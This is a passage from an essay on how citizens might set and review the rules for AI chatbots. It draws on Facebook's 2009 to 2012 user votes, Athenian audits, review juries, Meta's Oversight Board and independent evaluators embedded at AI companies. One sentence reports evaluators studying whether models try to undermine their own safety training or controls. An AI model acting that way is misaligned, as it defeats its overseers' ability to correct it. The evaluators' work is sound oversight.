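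### Facebook's user votes

Facebook has let its users vote on its rules. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos report in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that in February 2009 the company changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. Many users protested. Facebook (2009) then announced that users could comment on future policy changes and, if interest was high enough, vote on them. The company set the threshold for a vote at 7,000 comments. The result would be binding only if more than 30% of active users voted, and the process did not cover product decisions.

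Julius Harper, who helped run a protest group, called the idea "remarkable" in Facebook's announcement. Greenemeier's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* reports that he and others soon indicated that the promise was hollow, because the 30% threshold already meant 52.5 million people.

| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | What voters chose | What Facebook did |
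|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | New rules, 74% | Adopted the new rules |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | Old rules, 87% | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | Old rules, 88% | Adopted the new rules, which ended the votes |

Facebook's first vote was on whether to adopt new governing documents, which stated, among other things, that users own their information. The company had cut almost 40 pages of legal text to fewer than six, but only 0.32% of users voted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook accepted the result anyway because it was the outcome the company wanted. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that Facebook's general counsel said the company would lower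 the 30% turnout threshold. ITPro also quotes researchers who had dismissed the vote beforehand as "democracy theatre".

The turnout threshold for a binding vote was still 30% in June 2012, when the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems organised enough comments to force a second vote. This time users voted against Facebook. In its response, reprinted in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, the company said that the result was only advisory because so few people had voted, and that it would adopt its changes that day.

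On 21 November 2012, the day before Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed ending the votes and gave people a week to comment. Its vice president Elliot Schrage argued that the 7,000-comment trigger had encouraged quantity over quality, and offered webcasts and a way to put questions to the chief privacy officer instead (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). Earlier that year, he had suggested that regulators now supplied a new layer of accountability (Schrage, 2012, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*). Facebook bundled the proposal with new message filters and data sharing with Instagram, and users had to accept or reject the whole package. Schrage announced the result and the adoption of the changes in the same post (Schrage, 2012, *Our Site Governance Vote*).

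Low turnout did cause the failure, as Frazier says, but Facebook wrote the turnout rule and was responsible for telling people about the vote. Schrage mentions emails and notices in news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues read 5,269 comments from the final weeks and found users complaining that the email had gone to spam or arrived after voting closed. They also point out that Facebook knew how to do better, because it had taken part in a 2010 experiment on 61 million users which showed that its messages could raise turnout in a US congressional election.

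As Facebook grew, it became easier to collect the 7,000 comments that triggered a vote and harder to reach the 30% turnout that made the result binding. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out this mismatch at the time. Below 30% the company decided, so users who ignored the email about a vote were in effect voting for that outcome. By the final vote, comments from about one user in 150,000 were enough to trigger a vote, but a binding result needed 475 times as many voters as took part.

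Turnout rules can distort a vote even when the threshold is realistic. Suppose a vote counts only if at least 30 of 100 people take part, and 16 people support a proposal while 14 oppose it. The proposal passes if all 30 vote, but fails if one opponent stays home, because turnout drops to 29. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes instead, such as 16, removes the opponents' incentive to stay home.

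The main weakness of Facebook's December 2012 vote was that the voters had selected themselves. The company could plausibly claim that they were unusually angry, an excuse that a lottery would have removed. The number of voters, 668,872, was large enough. If Facebook had drawn that many users at random and all of them had voted, the result would have matched the view of all users to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

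### Who should vote on a chatbot's rules

An AI company would find it easiest to let its users vote, as Facebook did, because it can reach them all. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Users have to live with the rules, but so do people who have never opened the app. If the model fails to argue with a man who is sending the family's savings to a swindler, his wife could lose her home too. If it talks enough people out of supporting a political party, the whole country could get a different government.

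Citizens of a country are a better electorate for rules like the one on party politics. Governments keep lists of voters and have officials who can run a secret ballot without the company's help. According to the Government of British Columbia, the province's referendum law used the definition of a voter in its election law. But if Britain held the vote, British voters would be setting rules for users in Nigeria and Brazil. A national vote could avoid this by covering only conversations in that country, if the company is willing to train or instruct its model differently in different countries.

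Nobody has a list of everyone affected, so letting them all vote would be difficult, though it sounds fairest. Even with a list, a simple majority vote would let a few populous countries outvote the rest. Following the Canadian thresholds, a text could instead need a majority of all votes and also a majority in, say, six of ten world regions. The second condition would guard against support concentrated in a few places, as in Ontario, where the proposal's few local majorities all came from one city. The regions would have to be fixed before the panel begins, because whoever draws them afterwards could influence the result.

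Rules for all of a model's users probably need to be ratified by voters from many countries, including people who don't use the model. A company can't reach all of those voters by emailing its customers, which is one of the stronger reasons to use a random sample.

### Fake accounts, long texts and second tries

Fake accounts do the most damage when few real people vote. If 100 million users could vote on the persuasion rules and turnout was 0.063%, as in Facebook's last vote, 63,000 people would vote. If they split 71 to 29 like the panel, an advertiser could defeat the rules with about 26,500 fake accounts. At 30% turnout, the advertiser would need 12.6 million. Facebook limited its first vote to people who had been active by the day before the announcement. This stops anyone from creating accounts to sway the vote, but not from buying old ones. Checking passports would work better, but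 it would exclude people without them and give the company more sensitive data.

Length is a harder problem. Few users will read a document like Claude's constitution before voting on it, and a single vote on the whole document would repeat Facebook's mistake of making people accept or reject everything together. The persuasion panel's text is short enough for a ballot. For a longer specification, the panel could pick the three or four rules that divided it most and write an Oregon-style page on each. The other rules would take effect unless a petition challenged them.

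Some questions need more than two options. Suppose the public divides over the restaurant as the panel did, with 40% wanting the model to argue only when someone is deceived or mistaken, 31% wanting it to argue whenever savings are at risk, and 29% wanting it never to argue. If the ballot offers only the second and third options, the 40% have to choose between two rules they dislike. If voters can rank all three, the first option probably wins, because as a compromise it would beat the second by 69 to 31 and the third by 71 to 29. A panel that prefers the second option has a motive to leave the first off the ballot, so the ballot should include any option supported by a quarter of the panel's members.

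The ballot should also state what happens if people vote no. In the Canadian and Irish referendums, a no vote left the old law in force. An AI model still has to follow some rules after a no vote, and if rejection hands the decision back to the company, the company gains from a confusing text and a dull campaign. It would be safer to keep the last rules that the public approved. At the first vote there are no such rules, so the company's own rules could apply for six months while the panel tries again.

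When voters reject a panel's proposal, the panel doesn't learn why. After the persuasion rules failed, members wouldn't know whether voters thought the model argued too much or too little. The ballot could include a second question about this. British Columbia shows the risk of holding a second vote on the same text, though it had better reason than most to expect that vote to succeed.

If replacing a text written by the company's employees required 60% of the vote, a minority of voters could keep it in force, so a simple majority seems right. A higher threshold makes more sense later, once the rules in force have won a public vote.

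### A full vote, a second sample or a petition

Companies revise their models too often to hold a worldwide vote each time. Facebook proposed 12 policy changes in three years. Eleven of them needed 7,000 comments to go to a vote, and only two got that many. Two alternatives are cheaper than a full vote. One is to draw a second, larger group by lot and ask it to approve or reject the text. The other is to let the text take effect unless enough people sign a petition for a vote.

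| | Full vote | Second random sample | Petition that triggers a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Every eligible person who votes | About 2,000 people drawn by lot | Nobody, unless enough people sign |
| Chance of taking part, among 100 million users | Certain | 1 in 50,000 | Certain |
| How much they know | Often little | A few paid hours with the panel's statement | Signers care, but may have copied their complaint |
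| Danger from fake accounts | High at low turnout | Low, since organisers check each person | High for the signatures |
| Best use | A first text, or a major change | Routine revisions | A revision that angers people |

A sample of 2,000 is large enough to correct most flukes in a panel of 100. If 55% of the public would support a text after hearing the case for and against, a properly random sample of 2,000 would reject it less than once in 100,000 tries. If true support is 51%, the sample would reject it nearly one time in five, but neither result would be unreasonable when opinion is so evenly split. Real samples are less accurate because many of the people invited refuse, but they are still likely to be more representative than people who choose to click on an email.

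Members of the sample also have more reason than ordinary voters to read the text, since each of their votes counts for more. They would resemble Bouricius's jury of 400 and, like those jurors, could add a sentence explaining their votes. Recruiting enough people is practical. Landemore recalls that in 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about bullying in virtual reality.

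A sample gives the other 99.998% of users no part in the decision. A user whose main complaint is that she had no vote will find a second lottery as unsatisfying as the first. A petition helps her more, because she can start one. Facebook's experience suggests setting the number of signatures as a share of users, so that it grows with the company. With a threshold of 0.1%, a company with 100 million users would require 100,000 signatures, the same number as in Frazier's plan. Signatures should also come from several regions, so that one well-organised national campaign can't repeatedly force votes on everyone else.

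The persuasion panel could combine all three. The first version would go to a full vote, a second sample would approve each revision, and a petition could send a disputed rule to a full vote. Voters could also decide in a regular referendum, for example every four years, whether panels should go on setting the rules for persuasion. Vandamme sees this kind of referendum as a source of authorization. Voters would not have to follow each change of wording between referendums, but the result would not show whether a particular rule is good.

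### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed writing global rules for AI by starting with a quick draft and leaving approval for later. She would prefer years of face-to-face deliberation, ending in a global assembly, but doubts there is time.

In the first tier, language models would ask hundreds of millions of people, through the chatbots they already use, what AI should do and never do. The models would combine the answers into an interim draft within months. In the second tier, people from around the world would discuss the draft online with help from AI moderators, and could correct or replace parts of it. In the third, every country would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. The results would go to a global assembly, which could "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier versions.

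Landemore's plan reverses the order used in British Columbia, where a panel wrote a proposal and the public then voted on it. Her plan consults the public first and has a global assembly approve the result. The assembly would be far smaller than the consultation it was judging, so its approval would add careful thought but no wider consent. Only the referendums would let most people accept or reject a finished text, and Landemore makes those optional. That may be realistic, since many governments would refuse to hold a referendum and some would rig it. But it would leave most of the world's people without a vote on the text, even though they had a say at the start.

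She admits that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. The comparison also weakens her case, because women in many of those countries waited more than a century for the vote. An interim text on AI could last just as long. Companies would train models on it, and after a few years their products, customers and tests would all depend on it.

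The finished document wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments cite against those who break it. She also expects refusal to have consequences, because countries and companies that stayed out could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. Those consequences depend on a large coalition forming first. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and to guarantee that companies don't end up controlling a process they began.

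Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the first draft becomes entrenched, if time allows, but nothing in her plan would make this happen. The companies running the first tier would have little reason to pay for a third tier that might overrule the first. An expiry date would put some pressure on them. If the interim draft lapsed after two years unless an assembly or a referendum had approved it, a company that wanted to keep its rules would have to help organise the vote.

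## Review and sanctions by other bodies

A public vote can throw out a panel's rules, but it is a poor way to find out whether a member took money or the organisers hid a witness from the panel. Voters can't demand documents and have little time to read them. A smaller body that can ask questions and impose penalties would do this better. The ancient Athenians, who chose most of their officials by lot, had several such bodies.

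### How Athens examined its officials

Before taking office, every Athenian official went through a screening called dokimasia, at which any citizen could object. The Council or a court asked whether his parents were citizens, whether he treated them well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service, but did not test whether he could do the job.

The citizens' assembly voted ten times a year on whether officials were doing their work properly, and it could suspend an official and send him for trial. At the end of his term, each official faced an examination called the euthynai, or "straightening". Ten accountants checked any public money he had handled, and ten other examiners took complaints about everything else. The examiners could dismiss a complaint or pass it to a court, where a jury of several hundred citizens decided. An official convicted of theft or bribery had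 to pay ten times the sum involved. No official could leave the country or give away his property until he had passed the examination.

Unlike the fixed penalties in the earlier bribery example, a fine proportional to the bribe can outweigh a bribe of any size. If investigators catch one in five panel members who take bribes, a fine of ten times the bribe would cost those members, on average, twice what they gained. But a member who took £100,000 would owe £1 million, and few people chosen by lot could pay it.

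Athens also had a remedy for bad decisions, the graphe paranomon. Any citizen could prosecute the man who had proposed a decree, on the grounds that it broke an existing law. The prosecution suspended the decree until a jury had heard the case. If the jury convicted the proposer, the decree lapsed and he usually paid a fine. After three convictions he lost the right to make proposals. The proposer could no longer be punished after a year, but the decree could still be challenged. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for most workers, which discouraged spiteful prosecutions. The orator Aeschines won less than a fifth in 330 BC, when he prosecuted a man for proposing a gold crown for his rival Demosthenes, and he left the city.

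Athens punished only the man who proposed the decree, so the thousands of citizens who voted for it risked nothing. The 71 members of the persuasion panel who voted for the rule are in the same position as those citizens. It would be hard to name a proposer, because the members drafted the rule together. The closest equivalent is probably the organisers who supplied a first draft, or the company that worded the question.

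Vandamme calls the Athenian practices particularly harsh, but Athens still filled its posts. Historians estimate that it filled about 1,100 by lot each year, including the 500 seats on the Council, from perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens. Men volunteered for the draw, so nobody can count those who didn't because they feared a trial. The screening would be easier to adopt than the fines. An auditor could check that a person drawn for the panel doesn't work for the company or own many of its shares, without asking about her views on AI.

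### What a reviewer would judge

A reviewer can judge how members behaved (conduct), whether the panel followed its rules and stayed within its remit (procedure), or whether its decision was right (substance). Vandamme weighs several modern forms of review against the risks of making members less independent and people less willing to serve, which publicity also carries. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because hardly anyone has tried these mechanisms on a panel chosen by lot.

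| Mechanism | Who decides | What it judges | Cost to independence | Cost to participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | A committee, the members or both | Conduct | Low, if the rules are specific | Low |
| Removal by fellow members | The other members | Conduct | High, if a bare majority is enough | Moderate |
| Review jury | New people drawn by lot | Conduct and procedure | Moderate | Moderate, since members may have to testify |
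| Court review | Judges | Procedure and rights | Low, if judges stick to these | Low |
| Legislative veto | Elected politicians | Substance | High | Low |
| Individual recall | Voters | Conduct in theory, anything in practice | High | High |
| Collective recall | Voters | Mostly substance | High, unless it is hard to trigger | Moderate |

### Members judging members

Members could take an oath or sign a code of conduct when they join. A code works best if an outsider could tell whether someone had broken it, as with a duty to declare gifts or a ban on private meetings with lobbyists. A vaguer duty, such as to "act in the public interest", would let the majority accuse members who disagreed with them of breaking the code.

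Fellow members are the first to see misconduct, but their quarrels and friendships may bias how they judge it. The Brussels regional parliament runs deliberative committees in which politicians sit with citizens chosen by lot. According to Vandamme, the rapporteurs who report on a committee's work are drawn by lot from the participants, and a rapporteur can be recalled only if 90% of the other participants agree.

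The persuasion panel shows why expelling a member takes 90% of the vote. If it took only two-thirds of the other 99 members, or 66 votes, the 71 who supported the rule could expel the 29 who opposed it one at a time. At 90% they would need 90 votes, so at least 19 of the remaining dissenters would have to join them. But ten friends could also block the expulsion of a member who took a bribe, so members should deal only with behaviour in the room, such as bullying at the discussion tables, and send accusations of bribery to an outside investigator.

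### Juries that review

A jury of strangers has no loyalty to the people it reviews. The most detailed design for such a jury is in *Constituency Juries* (2025), which proposes juries to supervise elected representatives rather than panels chosen by lot. About 50 residents of each constituency would be required to serve for three months. Every month they would prepare for most of a week and then question their representative in public. They could issue a formal reprimand or trigger an election in which voters decide whether to keep the representative.

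The French politician Ségolène Royal seemed to suggest something similar in 2006. One conservative deputy asked whether she wanted people's courts in the style of Pol Pot or Mao, but 59% of the French public liked the idea and 34% opposed it. Royal withdrew it within a week.

*Constituency Juries* argues that jurors need both the power to punish representatives and a duty to hear their explanations. Representatives would treat the monthly session as a nuisance if jurors couldn't penalize them, and jurors who didn't have to hear an explanation would punish any broken promise, even one that circumstances had made foolish to keep. Judging a law also takes less time than writing one, so jurors can serve for short periods.

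A member of parliament stays in office for years, whereas the persuasion panel finishes after six days and four evenings. A review jury for it would meet once, perhaps six months after the company released a model trained on the rules, and would question the organisers and a few willing members. It could reprimand them, but it could not remove them from office because the panel would already have ended.

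The jury should also consider a narrow question. If it asks whether the rule on savings is right, it becomes a second panel with less time and evidence. It could instead ask whether the members heard both sides, whether anyone concealed an interest, and whether the published reasons address the main objections. If it finds a failure on any of these points, the jury could send the rule to the next panel without saying what should replace it.

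Even a fairly drawn jury can, by chance, have a majority for a sanction that most of the public wouldn't support. If 40% of the public would support a reprimand after hearing the case, a random jury of 50 has about a 6% chance of containing a majority for it. *Constituency Juries* would require a motion for a recall election to pass at two sessions in a row, with a third of the jurors replaced in between. If the jurors who stay don't change their minds, this reduces the chance only to about 2%, because most of the jury is the same. Requiring majorities on two separate juries would reduce it to about 0.3%, so a serious sanction against a panel should need the approval of two separate juries.

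### Courts and parliaments

Courts are good at deciding whether a body has exceeded its powers. If the persuasion panel had added a rule on what the company may charge for the chatbot, a judge could strike it out as beyond the panel's remit without forming a view on the price. A judge could also protect rights, for example if a rule made the model argue with people who give their savings to a church but not with those who give to a secular charity. Panel members would rarely have to appear in court, because the challenge would be to the rule.

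In most legal systems, however, this kind of review applies to public bodies, and a panel that a company convenes isn't one. A user could sue the company under consumer or discrimination law, but the court would judge the product. To make the panel itself reviewable, the company would have to appoint an arbitrator in the panel's founding terms and say who may bring a case.

Rights can also be interpreted broadly. The user who thinks adults have the right to ruin themselves could argue that the rule on savings violates her autonomy. If the arbitrator agreed, one lawyer would overrule 71 citizens on the question the company had asked them. The founding terms should therefore include a short list of the rights the arbitrator may enforce.

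A parliament with a veto would openly judge the substance of the panel's values, and voters could punish the parliament at the next election. But its parties would have an interest in the panel's rule on party politics, and panel members would be tempted to write whatever they expected the parliament to pass.

Lobbyists target whoever holds power. In a discussion on Equality by Lot, a commenter describes a British bill, since withdrawn, that would have required a minister to include in the national climate strategy any proposal with 66% support in a citizens' assembly. The commenter expected very intense lobbying of the members, from green industries as well as the usual lobbyists. If politicians could veto the members' proposals, some of that lobbying would shift to the politicians, who are more used to it.

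If a country wants a veto, its parliament could have 60 days to reject a rule in a recorded vote and give its reasons. A rejected rule would go back to the panel. The veto should cover only conversations in that country. Parliaments can already pass laws on AI, so a veto would mainly let them act faster.

### Recalling a panel

Recall lets voters remove people before their term ends. Vandamme doubts that it suits individual panel members, who did not seek office and are doing the public a favour. The threat of recall would especially discourage people with little self-confidence from serving, and the public would seldom know what any one member had said or done.

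Vandamme is more sympathetic to collective recall, in which enough signatures force a vote on dissolving the whole body. Latvia, Slovakia and six Swiss cantons allow this for elected assemblies. He would make it hard to trigger, so that voters use it only when a panel has departed seriously from public opinion and can't convincingly explain why. He also hopes that even a failed recall campaign would draw attention to the panel's work. But members might start to neglect foreigners and future generations, who can't sign a petition.

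The post on Equality by Lot that began the discussion describes a much harsher version. Every year, voters would decide whether to punish the current members of bodies chosen by lot and those who had served in each of the previous four years. Punishment would require yes votes from 60% of those voting and 30% of the whole electorate. If the vote passed, 70% of the current members would lose their seats. The state would seize the salaries of everyone punished and 70% of their wealth, and return the money only to those a special prosecutor found innocent.

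The post itself calls this a sledgehammer. Commenters object that a referendum would express the public's mood rather than its considered judgement, and that punishing the innocent along with the guilty would make members cynical. It would also wreck recruitment, since it is hard to see why an honest person would accept the invitation if she could lose most of her savings because some of her colleagues took bribes.

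Collective recall would have little effect on the persuasion panel because it has already disbanded. A petition for a vote on the rule would let people challenge the rule without punishing anyone. Recall makes more sense for a body that stays in office, such as Frazier's two-year Council.

### Who reviews the reviewers

Any reviewer can be lazy, biased or corrupt, so each one seems to need a reviewer of its own, without end. One commenter on Equality by Lot argues that if nobody in a society is trustworthy, nobody can carry out the punishments fairly. But if its courts and prosecutors are trustworthy, the commenter says, they can deal with corrupt members and the yearly referendum is unnecessary. This argument is too simple, because most institutions are trustworthy about some things and not others. A court may handle bribery well but still be a bad judge of when a chatbot should try to persuade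 people.

In Athens, the chain of review ended at the jury courts. Officials answered to jurors, and jurors answered to nobody, as an old juror boasts in a comedy by Aristophanes. The Athenians used hundreds of jurors, a secret ballot and the daily courtroom lottery to make the courts hard to corrupt. *Constituency Juries* instead limits the power of the last reviewing body. Its jurors can't remove a representative and can only put the question to the voters, so they need less oversight.

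The alternative to a final authority is a set of bodies that check one another. Suppose three reviewers each miss a corrupt rule 30% of the time and wrongly block a sound rule 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a corrupt rule only 2.7% of the time, but if each has a veto, together they will block 27% of sound rules. If the same company pays all three, they may well miss the same corrupt rules, and the extra reviews would then add delays but little protection.

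The bodies that review a panel would be less able to blame one another if the system failed if each decided a different question. An arbitrator could make the final decision on whether the panel stayed within its remit, a review jury on whether its members behaved properly, and voters in a wider ballot on whether the panel's rule is right. Outsiders would then know where to take a complaint.

### Meta's Oversight Board

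The Oversight Board, which Meta created, is the best-known final authority over a technology company's decisions. It has heard appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. Its rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta can reject the Board's policy advice but must reply to it.

In its most famous case, in 2021, the Oversight Board reviewed both the substance of a Facebook decision and the procedure behind it. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board agreed that a suspension was justified but found that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite ones. It required Facebook to follow its own rules but left the choice of penalty to the company, which was given six months to decide and chose a two-year suspension.

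Meta funds the Board through a trust that it set up with $130 million. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for an unwelcome ruling, but the money eventually runs out, and Meta decides whether to add more. Meta also controls the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily. It could still rule on posts under the new policy, but it could not restore the old one.

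A similar board for a chatbot could hear users' complaints and decide whether the model had followed the rules written by the citizens' panel. The company could then no longer change those rules at will. Individual rulings would achieve less than they do on Facebook, because Meta can restore a deleted post, but no ruling can undo the conversation in which the model talked the cook out of her restaurant. A ruling would matter only if the company had to add her conversation to its tests and every later model had to pass them.

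### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone also has to find out what the model does, and until recently outsiders saw little beyond its answers. In September 2026, several AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee level" access. Days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

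The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company. There should be several of them, with different expertise. They should be free to publish, subject only to short delays and limited redactions. The company should not be able to retaliate by suing them or cutting off their funding. They should see what senior employees doing comparable work can see. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and stand to gain work from these conditions, but the conditions are sensible, and a review jury or an arbitrator for a panel would need most of them too.

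Anthropic has partly met these conditions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's own test of independence bars evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate. However, Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture has been its partner in selling Claude to businesses since late 2025. This seems to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company.

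OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months with limited access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. Transluce's assessment will last six weeks.

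NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. This is also a weakness, because a company that grants access voluntarily can usually decline to renew it. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell people when it was denied access.

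None of these evaluators is assigned to check a citizens' rule, but some of their work is similar. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. With that kind of access, an evaluator could check whether engineers had trained the model on the narrow or the broad reading of the persuasion panel's rule. The evaluator could not determine which reading was better, because knowing how to measure manipulation doesn't mean knowing when a chatbot should argue with a man about his medicine.

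Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Shared beliefs can influence which risks people choose to measure, though they don't make a measurement wrong. A panel could help by choosing some of the questions and leaving the testing to the evaluators.

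Government evaluators don't need the companies' money. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States tests models through CAISI, the federal body that would assist Frazier's Council, and has also had a classified benchmarking process since June. Classified results don't help a user with a complaint. Governments also have a stake in what chatbots say about party politics, so they would be the wrong judges of the panel's rule on that subject, even if they were good at testing for weapons risks.

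### The planned Standards Authority

The companies also want a body to set standards for evaluators. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

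Under the plan, the Authority would write rules for pre-release tests and for how developers report safety incidents, and it would decide which outside auditors are qualified. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

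Their model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry, but it works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI companies' self-regulator would have no such agency above it, so no public body would have the job of overruling the Authority if it certified a lenient auditor.

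The pool of people who could staff it is also small. According to 李's Chinese-language account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the companies had discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its founder also advised the body that certifies evaluators, people would fairly ask who was checking METR, even if its work was excellent.

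According to the same account, the Authority also plans to work out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises. This could help a citizens' panel, because if a company promised to train its model on the panel's text, a certified auditor could check that it had done so. But the Authority would judge only whether the company kept its promise, and the Authority's founders would have no reason to make such promises compulsory.

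### When the panel is the reviewer

Ordinary people may be better suited to judging what a company has done than to writing rules for what it should do. *Constituency Juries* cites Bagg's argument that the right job for people chosen by lot is oversight, which means looking for signs of capture or corruption in particular decisions. Judging a past decision involves a narrower question than writing a rule, and the evidence already exists. A company also gains less by bribing people who can't write its rules.

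For example, a jury of 50 could spend a week on whether the pilot that OpenAI began in November keeps the pledge Altman made in September. Its members would read the pledge and the agreements, hear from the evaluators and question someone from the company. They would need to decide whether the pledge had been broken and whether the excuse was good enough. People make such judgments all the time, and the jurors could do so without understanding how to train a model.

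The excuse might be good. *Constituency Juries* gives the example of Britain's Liberal Democrats, who campaigned in 2010 against any rise in university fees and within months voted to almost triple them. Their MPs could have told a jury that they had to compromise with their coalition partners, and some jurors might have accepted that. OpenAI could likewise argue that full access would expose customers' data or help thieves steal the model. The jurors could ask why access for six people for four months was the right compromise, and whether the company planned to extend it.

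If a technical failure in a model harms somebody, evaluators should find the cause, since that requires speed and expertise, and a jury can later judge whether the company took reasonable care. Members of the panel that wrote the rule shouldn't sit on that jury, because they would be tempted to blame the engineers for problems caused by the panel's own vague wording. They could testify about what they had meant.

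A jury like this could reprimand the company. *Constituency Juries* would allow a reprimand of a representative to be sent to every address in the constituency. An AI company could give a reprimand similar force by agreeing in advance to show it to users inside the chatbot, in the jury's own words. In the cook's case, the jury would hear from her, from an evaluator who had put her request to the model 100 times, and from the engineer who decided that the model could keep arguing.

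## Holding organisers and AI companies to account

Even if every member of the persuasion panel was honest, listened to the witnesses and gave real reasons, the public could still end up with rules that nobody answers for. This is because other people wrote the question, picked the witnesses, edited the summary and decided what to do with it. Organisers and companies are in some ways easier to hold to account than the members, because they stay in business after the panel ends and have reputations and money to lose.

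### Learning or steering

Vandamme gives four reasons why a panel might depart from public opinion. He considers the departure legitimate if members learn new facts or come to accept a minority's view, but blames the members if they pursue their own interests. He blames the organisers if they distort the members' judgement, deliberately or through bad choices, by slanting the question, the sample, the list of experts or the committee in charge, or by letting a few confident speakers dominate.

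Outsiders can't easily tell whether panel members changed their minds because they learned something or because the organisers steered them. Suppose half of British adults support the rule on life and savings, but 71% of the panel supports it after 60 hours. The members may have learned how swindlers work, or the organisers may have invited three fraud victims and nobody whose honest plans a chatbot had mistaken for fraud.

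Two organisers could test their influence by running separate panels on the same question, each with its own witnesses. If both panels were simple random samples and the organisers made no difference, a gap of 13 points or more would occur by chance only about one time in 20. If the second panel passed the rule by 52 votes to 48, the organisers' choices would be a more likely explanation for the gap than chance. The test doubles the cost, so it makes sense only for the most important rules.

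A slant is easier to correct if it is caught early. Vandamme wants organisers to justify their design in public before the panel starts, while they can still change it. The persuasion panel's organisers could publish the draft question and the witness list a month ahead. If a consumer group noticed that the question left out subscriptions, the organisers would have to add them or explain why not. During the meetings, the organisers would owe explanations first to the members, whom they might be misleading.

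Someone must also be able to replace bad organisers. When a government commissions a panel, the organisers usually answer to a committee, the committee to politicians and the politicians to voters. A firm hired by an AI company answers to that company, which may have gained from the organisers' bias. Concern for their reputation gives organisers some reason to be fair, as it does experts, but a firm that lost government work for running panels that rarely challenged their sponsors might appeal more to companies.

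### Climate Assembly UK

Nobody with power over policy had promised to respond to Climate Assembly UK, although its organisers were respected and six committees of the House of Commons had commissioned it to advise on how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Its 108 members began meeting in January 2020, finished online because of the pandemic, and reported that September.

Parliament had already put the 2050 date into law, so the members could not choose an earlier one, although the protest group Extinction Rebellion had demanded 2025. The organisers and experts also prepared many of the policy options the members voted on. One of the four experts who oversaw the evidence was the chief executive of the government's official climate advisory body, which later cited the assembly's findings in its own advice. The assembly's support for that body's approach was therefore less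 independent than it looked, though this does not make the findings wrong.

Six House of Commons select committees, rather than the government, commissioned Climate Assembly UK. Select committees can question ministers but can't make policy. The assembly's members backed an end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars between 2030 and 2035, and in November 2020 the government chose 2030. The government was consulting on bringing the date forward before the assembly reported, so the members may have made little difference. In July 2021 one of the six committees was still pressing ministers to act on the recommendations.

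### A promise without a filter

President Emmanuel Macron made a much stronger promise to the French climate convention. He set it up after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax, and asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. Lawyers helped the members write many of the proposals in a form the state could enact.

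The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days Macron refused three of them: a 4% tax on large dividends, a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways and a new preamble to the constitution. He gave his reasons, for instance that the tax would discourage investment. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others.

| What the convention proposed | What France enacted |
|---|---|
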